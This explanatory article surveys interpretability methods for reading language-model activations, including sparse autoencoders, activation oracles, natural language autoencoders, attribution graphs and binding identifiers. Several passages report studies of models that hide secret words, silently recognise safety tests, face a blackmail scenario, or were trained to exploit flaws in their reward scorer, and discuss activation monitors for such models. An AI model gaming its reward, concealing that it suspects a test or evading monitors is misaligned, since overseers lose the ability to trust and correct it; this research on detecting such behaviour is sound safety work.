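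*A is for Absorption* found this with the same word, "short", in Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a latent specific to that word instead. This second latent had absorbed part of the S direction, and the model relied on its contribution to name the word's first letter.

An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent. Extra passes don't help, because with the output directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) there is only one way to build the vector for "short". The reconstruction still contains the information about S, since the reconstruction's dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for both kinds of input. To use that information, you need to get the S direction from another source, such as a classifier trained on labelled words.

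### Hedging

An autoencoder with too few latents fails in another way, which researchers call hedging. Suppose it has a single latent for the same two features. If we ignore the penalty, the output direction with the lowest reconstruction error is about (0.85, 0.53), a mixture of both. Its average squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.1 for the true S direction.

For an ordinary word starting with S, the reconstruction is then (0.72, 0.45). The second component represents "short", which was absent from the original activation, so someone who trusted the output direction would wrongly conclude that the feature was present.

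The reconstruction error causes hedging and the sparsity penalty causes absorption, so fixing one can cause the other. With a second latent, the autoencoder no longer needs to mix features in one latent, but the second latent can then absorb the S feature.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Someone decoding a single activation can subtract the reconstruction from the real vector to see how much is missing. A large remainder is a sign that the list of latents is incomplete, but the list can be incomplete even when the remainder is small, as in the absorption example, where it was zero.

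*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear map from the original activation vector could predict about half of this remainder, called the error vector, and over 90% of its length. Wider autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same passages as narrower ones.

Missing dictionary entries would explain some of this. If a layer represents a feature that has no latent, and the feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, the remainder contains that feature at its true strength. A dot product with the missing direction predicts that strength exactly. Errors from latents switching on or off at the wrong point don't follow such a simple rule. Consistent with this, the paper reports fewer unlearned features in the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict.

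However, predicting the remainder doesn't identify what is in it. The activation vector already contains everything in the remainder, and the linear map only separates some of that out. The researcher still has to work out what the missing directions mean.

### Asking a language model about the vector

A dictionary can only return entries it has. Language models have a much larger vocabulary, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained several of them to answer arbitrary questions about activations. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The researcher writes a prompt with the layer number, a placeholder for each activation vector and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The vector enters after the oracle's second layer. If r is the residual stream at the placeholder and h is the activation vector, the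 new value is

r + ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

Dividing by ‖h‖ lets the oracle accept vectors from any layer, but it removes the vector's length. In the 120-degree layer, feature 1 at 0.2 and feature 1 at full strength would give the oracle the same input. The oracle can still use the relative strengths of features, because they change the vector's direction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

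- questions about the hidden instructions that a chatbot was following
- yes-or-no questions about texts, for example whether a statement is true
- requests to write the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model.

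One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. These oracles received activations from every token in the prompt, which is more than our researcher has. But the oracle did even better on the secret words with a single token's activation, so one vector can be enough.

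An oracle could also take a shortcut by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and inferring the answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) argues that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The proof that hidden states identify their prompts shows that the activation contains the information needed for this reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether an oracle could report information that was missing from the input text. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, gave the models only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food or sport. The oracles for the three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles had never seen the biographies,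 so any accuracy above chance had to come from the activations. This is good evidence that oracles do more than recover text, although most of their answers were wrong.

Those wrong answers are hard to spot because nothing in the training taught the oracles to express uncertainty. The question also influences the answer. If we ask whether a cat or a car produced an activation, an oracle may choose the likelier of the two even when neither did. The Bayes calculation had the same limitation, since it couldn't reveal a missing candidate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained similar oracles and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%. When they asked one about a request to bypass an electronic lock, it confidently described how memorable brand names are.

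*Building Better Activation Oracles* replaces some of the training data and feeds in activations from several layers and positions at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Describing the vector and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, do not use the question. They resemble sparse autoencoders, but with a few paragraphs of text instead of latents. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and approximately reconstructs the original vector. Training makes the reconstructed vector as similar as possible to the original.

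*Cycle consistent activation oracles*, a LessWrong post about independent work by Chalnev, describes nearly the same design. Chalnev's version scores only the direction of the rebuilt vector and ignores its length, as noted in the discussion under the post. Anthropic's version also ignores length, because it scales every vector to length 1.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Without further training, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists.

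The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and a description gets a higher reward when the reconstructor can use it to get closer to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and no human or model checks whether they are true.

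Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The imitated lists alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Even the best descriptions leave out about a fifth of the variation between vectors.

High scores would be worthless if the descriptions were a private code between the two models. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the words. In early runs without the imitation stage, however, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the scores kept rising.

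### True themes, false details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Some are easy to catch because they concern the input text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language summary of the work, cites a description that attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain them. In another case, the input was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

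Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

A made-up example shows how a false sentence can improve a reconstruction. Suppose the activation vector is (1, 0), where the first entry stands for Korean history and the second for one particular chronicle. The reconstructor produces (0.4, 0) from the rest of the description, which gives a squared error of 0.36. Adding a sentence that wrongly names the chronicle moves the output to (0.9, 0.3) and reduces the error to 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Training therefore favours the false sentence over no sentence. A true sentence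 about Korean history might reduce the error further, but training can reinforce it only if the verbaliser writes it.

Other false sentences may persist because they do little harm. Each description gets one score, so an invented quotation in an otherwise good description receives the same reward as the accurate sentences around it.

One could look for false sentences by deleting each sentence in turn and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets. On average, deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated ones. However, the results were too noisy to check individual descriptions reliably. A more practical check is whether a claim also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since repeated claims were more likely to be true.

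The paraphrasing test doesn't rule out every misleading code either. If the verbaliser always output the same king's name to indicate Korean history in general, and the reconstructor learned to decode the name that way, the claim about the king would be false, but reconstruction would still work after the text was translated into French.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't resolve collisions like those in the three-feature layer. A description of either combination could lead the reconstructor to the right vector, so the score couldn't be used to tell which combination had produced it.

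### Testing claims that the text can't settle

It is easy to check whether a text mentions a white jacket, but harder to check claims about what the model is doing internally, so the researchers looked for effects that those claims would predict.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. They edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked about half the time.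 Replacing the activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on the rhyme.

The edited description was the one that mentioned the white jacket. The same few paragraphs contained both a theme that the model used to choose its rhyme and a quotation that the verbaliser had made up.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edited words don't name the answer. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions produced a vector that made the model give odd numbers much more often. The setup was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

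They also tested whether descriptions can show that a model represents its situation as a test when it doesn't say so in writing. In one safety test, a description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", but the model's written reasoning didn't mention this suspicion. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned one. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. Among ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

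The share of transcripts showing awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test". These results support the general theme, but the percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed this awareness less often than the model's own writing did.

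### An entry the dictionary lacked

An auditing exercise gives the clearest comparison between the two kinds of reader. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from documents about an invented Oxford study. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

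The sparse autoencoder had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scoring system, so no decoder using the autoencoder's dictionary could have returned that idea. The verbaliser could describe the idea, and some of its descriptions named the Oxford study.

It is less clear that the verbaliser got its information about the study from the activation. The researchers had made it from a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights already contained what that model had learned about the study. A faint trace of the study in the activation could have been enough for the verbaliser to produce the rest. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the information was true and useful, but it matters a lot to someone decoding an activation, because the description may combine what the vector contains with what is stored in the verbaliser's weights. The experiment with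 invented biographies gives clearer evidence, because that oracle's weights held no information about the biographies.

The verbaliser's knowledge is side information, like a dictionary or base rates, and doesn't add a tag to the activation. The text can also vary between attempts because the verbaliser generates words partly at random, whereas an encoder always returns the same latents for the same vector.

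Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless sees a growing need to read activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, after long aiming for a full account of how models work. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Natural language autoencoders are only a partial answer, because Anthropic considers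 them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

A monitor can be useful even if it gets some details wrong, because it only has to direct someone's attention to a suspicious passage. But whether a cat or a car produced an activation is the kind of detail that these descriptions often get wrong.

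## Tracing where an activation came from and what it does

A programmer who finds an untagged union in an unfamiliar program can interpret its bytes by looking for the code that wrote the value and the code that reads it next. A researcher can do much the same with a network, because they have its weights and can record every component's output on a given input. Both the weights and the recorded outputs are side information. The weights are the same for every input, like a dictionary, but the outputs change with each input, like a tag.

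### Which components wrote the value

At each position in the text, a transformer's residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token. Layers of neurons and attention heads then add vectors to it, and the attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. A neuron in a later layer takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates as its input, so that input can be split into one term for each earlier component.

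Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the three features from the first example: "cat" with the direction (0.8, 0.6), "car" with (0.8, −0.6) and "tree" with (−1, 0). A ReLU neuron reads only the first coordinate, and its activation is 0.6. Three earlier components account for all of it:

| Component | Vector it added | Contribution to the neuron's input |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
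| Attention head | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Earlier layer of neurons | (−0.3, 0) | −0.3 |
| Total | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 |

The last column identifies the components exactly, but it doesn't identify the features they carried. The attention head would also have contributed 0.8 if it had added the car feature at full strength, or the cat and car features at half strength each.

The researcher can look at the head's whole output, which matches "cat". This is the same decoding problem as in the earlier sections, applied to a different vector. It may be easier here because the head's output points along a feature's direction, while the total, (0.6, 0.6), doesn't. Looking at a component's output helps only if the component adds few features at a time, and a layer of neurons can add a great many.

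A head's output can be split further, because it is a sum over the positions the head attends to. If nearly all of the 0.8 came from the position of the word "cat", that word is evidence about which feature produced the activation. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the head may have copied some other property of the word, such as its first letter.

Transformers rescale the residual stream before it reaches a neuron, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually treat the recorded factor as a constant, which keeps the sum of contributions exact for this input but makes it unreliable for predicting what would happen without one of the components. The split also covers only the neuron's input before the ReLU. Without the head, that input would be −0.2 and the activation 0, so removing the head lowers the activation by 0.6 even though the head contributed 0.8 to the input.

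### When a later layer cancels an earlier one

Suppose another layer then adds (−0.8, −0.6), which cancels the cat feature the first head added, and a second head adds the car feature, (0.8, −0.6). The neuron's input is 0.6 again. A list of contributions shows the two heads tied for the largest, at 0.8 each, but only the car feature remains in the residual stream.

When a later layer cancels a feature that an earlier one wrote, it does the nearest thing in a network to overwriting a union. Cancelling is harder because the layer must first read the vector to cancel it reliably, whereas a program can write to a union without knowing what it holds. An inexact cancellation leaves some of the old feature behind, just as writing 16 bits over a 32-bit number leaves half of the old number in place. Overwriting a union destroys the old bytes, but a researcher who recorded each component's output can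 still see that a head added a cat feature and that a later layer removed it.

The contributions alone don't show whether a layer removed a feature or merely outweighed it. If the cancelling layer had added a tree at strength 0.8 instead, its vector would have been (−0.8, 0), and this neuron would have received the same −0.8, but the cat would still be there for any neuron that reads the second coordinate. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher needs the dictionary to follow the running total along each feature direction from layer to layer.

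### Following features instead of components

The rest of a program can treat a value differently from the code that wrote it. A C program can store 1.0 in `real` and then read the same bytes through `whole`. Similarly, a neuron that reads along the cat direction responds to a car as it would to a weak cat signal. If a variable's meaning comes from the operations that use it, as Olah argued, the researcher needs to know what reads an activation as well as what wrote it.

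Tracing the effects of thousands of neurons forwards by hand is infeasible, and most of the neurons are polysemantic, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for this purpose in 2024. A transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts the layer's output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. The transcoder uses a wider set of units, of which only a few are active at once. These units are latents like an autoencoder's, but each one also describes a step of computation, including what it responds to and what it then adds to the residual stream.

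Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to the cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent reads from one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million latents for a small 18-layer model, and replaced all the model's neurons with it. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.)

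Half isn't good enough for explaining a particular output, so for each prompt they make a corrected copy. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values. The input to every latent is then an exact sum over earlier nodes, with terms of the form

contribution = activation of the earlier latent × weight between the two latents

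This is the sum from the three-component table, but its terms now belong to latents with readable labels. In an attribution graph, the latents, input tokens and possible outputs are nodes, and the contributions are arrows between them. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

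In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also has a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

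Examining a latent's inputs can also correct its label. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one latent meant "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that tended to follow its activations, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

But the graphs also have the cancellation problem. To rank nodes by influence, Ameisen and colleagues either ignore the signs of the contributions or set the negative ones to zero. Ignoring signs makes a latent and the latent that cancels it both look important, while zeroing the negative contributions leaves the cancelled latent with its influence and makes the one that cancelled it disappear. The graphs also show only active latents by default, so they omit any latent that others have completely suppressed. Suppression was the main part of the explanation in one case, where latents for "can't answer" are normally on and recognising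 a familiar name turns them off.

### What the error nodes hide

The corrected copy gives exactly the same outputs as the original model only because the corrections supply whatever is missing. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which contribute to later latents but have no inputs or labels. They come from the same kind of unexplained remainder that sparse autoencoders leave.

The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through no error nodes. In an example graph, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. A more lenient score, which gives each node partial credit for the share of its inputs that come from latents, was nearly the same for both, at 0.80 and 0.78.

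Shorter paths probably explain most of the gap. For another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step had an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 2.3 steps would avoid them all about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for a path of 3.7 steps.

The shorter path is easier to read, but it is less clear that it matches what the original model does. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders show a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version collapses into latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues also saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

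When error nodes dominate a graph, we can't use it to trace an activation to its source. One user asked for malware in a message written in scrambled capitals ("TAhT SEaRChEs"), and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the latents for refusal. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

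Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attends where it does. For example, when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this to a latent that is active on the text after "(B)". This shows that information moved from option B to the answer, but not why the model attended to B rather than A or C, which is the main thing an explanation of the answer needs to cover.

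### Changing the value and watching the output

A graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, so researchers test it on the original model. A programmer could run a similar test by changing the union's bytes in a debugger and seeing what the program prints. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

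More systematic tests partly support the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but got much worse over many layers.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) suggests that it matters a lot which part of an activation one changes. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts that a model can put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the residual stream makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later in the text. They averaged this over a thousand prompts so that the direction reflects a general tendency rather than one particular sentence. At any moment, at most about 25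 of these directions are strongly active. They use the name "J-space" for what those few directions can express, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for conscious thought.

They then split vectors that represent whole concepts, such as "soccer", into two parts. The J-space part was a mixture of 16 of the word directions and held only 6 to 7% of the concept vector's variance, and the remainder held the rest. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, for example a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the item for another using only one of the two parts, and scaled every change to the same size.

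| Test | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: new item reaches the five likeliest outputs | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step question: new answer becomes the likeliest output | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The naming result is partly built in, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on output words. The two-step questions are a stricter test because the swapped concept isn't the answer. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changes the answer from 8 to 6, though neither animal is named in the prompt or the output. Here the J-space part held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. The last column shows that much of the effect the remainder did have depended on later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

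So a feature's share of an activation is a poor guide to how much later computation depends on it. A sparse autoencoder learns by minimising reconstruction error, so training pushes it to capture the 93%.

The effect of an edit also depends on what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in the J-space in both cases, but the model used it only for the first task. An edit that leaves the output unchanged therefore doesn't show that the feature was absent or unused, because the part of the model that uses the feature may be reading another copy of it.

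### Do networks write tags of their own?

A network could in principle itself store a tag for a polysemantic neuron, like the imagined 26th feature that separates program code from novels. The best-documented candidate is slightly different because it records which things in a text belong together.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. They proposed that it adds a binding identifier to the activations of each pair:

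- Alice + identifier 0, France + identifier 0
- Bob + identifier 1, Thailand + identifier 1

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with the same identifier. If the identifiers are vectors that the model simply adds, one can estimate the difference between them by averaging over many texts with different names and countries. Adding that difference to France's activations and subtracting it from Thailand's should make the model believe that Alice lives in Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt tried this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and measured how often the answers still matched the text:

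| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's city, since guessing would have been right about half the time. Exchanging both sets of identifiers restored the original pairs, as the theory predicts. The identifiers also worked across tasks. In texts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes restored 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own identifiers.

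The identifier fits the definition of a tag quite well, because it belongs to a particular value, differs between values, and affects what the network does. It shares the activation's coordinates instead of having a separate field, so a researcher needs to know the identifier directions to read it. It is also less clear-cut than a programmer's tag, because identifiers can lie anywhere in a continuous space, and the model failed to distinguish them when they were close together.

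But the identifier on an activation links it to Bob without showing whether the "cat" or "car" feature made a given neuron respond. If both features activate the same neuron, attaching the same identifier to both leaves them just as hard to distinguish.

According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), later work found that the identifiers encode the order in which a text mentions things, and that editing this order changes which things the model pairs up. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) likewise finds that models address stated facts by order of mention. These findings can be consistent with an experiment in which Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations to different positions and saw little change, because a model could fix a pair's order number when it first reads the pair and keep it in the activations afterwards.

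Order of mention turns out to be a poor tag in long lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with sentences like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. They replaced the activation at the end of the question with one from a different list, where the question was about Ann, Ann came second and the answer was pie. What the model says next shows what the activation contained:

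- "jam" if it contained a position, since Joe and jam come second in the original list
- "ale" if it contained the name Ann
- "pie" if it pointed directly to the answer

With 20 pairs, position controlled the answer only near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs. Names and direct pointers compensated for much of position's weaker influence there. A formula combining position, names and direct pointers predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found separate subspaces for order and for names in the part of the attention mechanism that determines which tokens the model attends to. Attribution graphs leave this part out.

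A network may not learn tags if it can solve its task without them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB, and tested whether they could switch a network from one rule to the other by swapping its internal markers for "A" and "B". The swap worked 98% of the time when any token could play either role, but hardly ever when each token always had the same role in training, although those networks solved the task just as well on similar data. A union's tag is likewise redundant if the values already show which source they came from. The networks without the marker failed when the tokens' roles were reversed, unless they had trained on a large vocabulary. In a second task, on pairing things with their attributes, binding identifiers also depended on varied training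 data. The type of network made no difference.

A method that reads a network's activations can miss such tags even when they exist. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space records who does what to whom. They trained simple classifiers to tell from an activation whether, say, the doctor in a sentence was treating someone or being treated. The classifiers were almost always right on the full residual stream of three open models, but on the J-space alone they did worse than on a random subspace of the same size. Removing the ten most active word directions specifically damaged this kind of pairing in only one of the three models. A monitor that reads the J-space could therefore report "model", "user" and "deceive" but not who was planning to deceive whom.

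## Checking that the reading is right

Someone who concludes that the cat feature produced an activation is making several claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

### Four claims in one

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The activation vector contains information about cats | Some decoder predicts cats in new texts better than a guess made without the vector |
| The decoder in use can read this information | That decoder's values match the labels to within a stated error |
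| The direction is the network's own | The direction matches a known one or, where none is known, beats random ones and reappears in other training runs |
| The network uses the feature | Changing the feature changes later computation as predicted |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists these four among six levels of claim. The other two apply to a whole explanation. One is that the network behaves the same when reconstructions replace its activations, and the other is that the explanation predicts the results of experiments it wasn't fitted to.

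Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A decoder may read a feature's value accurately even when many dictionaries fit the same activations. A later layer may use a feature that no decoder can read to the required accuracy.

Even the first claim can pass a test for the wrong reason. The survey describes classifiers that read the state of a chess game from a network's activations. For the right to castle, they scored 0.89 out of 1 on a network with random weights. Castling rights correlate with the move number, so the classifiers could succeed without any representation of the board. Running the same classifier on an untrained copy of the network can expose this problem.

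### Networks with known features

Chess is useful here because researchers know the correct position after every move. In the study the survey describes, single latents from the best dictionaries scored 0.48 at identifying properties of the board. Dictionaries trained on the random network scored 0.11, so the best dictionaries had captured something the network learned. But linear classifiers scored 0.98 on the same activations, so the dictionaries had missed a lot.

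Artificial activations allow a stricter test because the feature directions are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the right sparsity, and counted a feature as found if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's output direction.

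When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained 67% of the variance in the activations but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7 to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

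Twenty active features are very crowded in 100 dimensions, and BatchTopK did far better on Tang and colleagues' less crowded data. Still, TopK's success shows that the directions could be found. A researcher should be particularly wary of a reading that involves a rare feature.

### Right direction, silent latent

A latent can have the right direction and still be inactive when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measures how often this happens in a small artificial network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on its activations, a good one with four active latents per input and a deliberately degraded one with 13.

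For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent with the closest output direction, then presented the feature alone 500 times. In the good dictionary, 2 of the 22 matched latents were never active, compared with 17 in the degraded one.

The paper's abstract says the 17 latents passed the usual bar for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.90, but the detailed results show that only one of them did. Bal also repeated the experiment with a stricter procedure that makes runs reproducible. This time 18 of the degraded dictionary's matches passed the bar, and 3 of those latents were silent. The good dictionary again had 2 silent latents out of 22. The degraded dictionary's rate changed too much between the two runs to quote as a general figure.

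The two failures in the good dictionary had almost perfect matches by direction, with cosine similarities above 0.999. Bal traced them to features stored as opposites. Features 1 and 8 point in opposite directions along the same line in activation space, like the earlier pair that shared a dimension and differed only in sign. The latent matched to both was active for feature 1 and never for feature 8, because the encoder removes negative values. The matching rule ignored the sign, so it counted a latent pointing the opposite way from feature 8 as a perfect match.

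Bal concludes that better training can't remove this problem, but the problem may come more from the matching rule than from the dictionary. Each feature is active in 5% of inputs, with a strength between 0 and 1. If a feature's direction has length 1, missing that feature completely would add about 0.017 to the average squared error. The total error for this type of dictionary was about 0.011, so some other latent was probably representing feature 8.

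Forcing the latent to a new value wouldn't have exposed the mistake. When Bal set it to a negative number, which its encoder never produces, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other features' outputs moved on average. So the latent could be used to add feature 8 but not to detect it. Someone who wants to read activations should first check that the latent is active on inputs that contain the feature, which takes only one pass through the encoder. This check also catches absorption, where a more specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

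Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 hand-written concepts and a much lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match. One of the seven matching latents was silent, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. Oddly, one latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal had to estimate each concept's direction from a few prompts, so the problem could be in those estimates or in the dictionary.

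### Random directions can look meaningful

When the true features are unknown, researchers can test whether a direction does better than a random one. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 coordinates in BERT's final hidden state and each of 33 random directions. Annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing where the set came from.

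| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| A coordinate | 80% |
| A random direction | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 14% |

The patterns also depended on the texts. Among Quora questions, coordinate 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date, and in novels, to people taking an object out of a pocket or case.

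Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble each other. Each collection of texts also occupies its own region of the space, so the farthest cluster changes with the collection. They recommend testing a description on several datasets.

The result is limited evidence against neurons because it concerns coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron with its own activation function might do better than a random direction. But the study shows that a convincing description is poor evidence that a direction is special.

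### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept the output directions fixed at random values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third kept the encoder's weights fixed at random values. The rest of each autoencoder trained normally.

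They used three common tests besides reconstruction:

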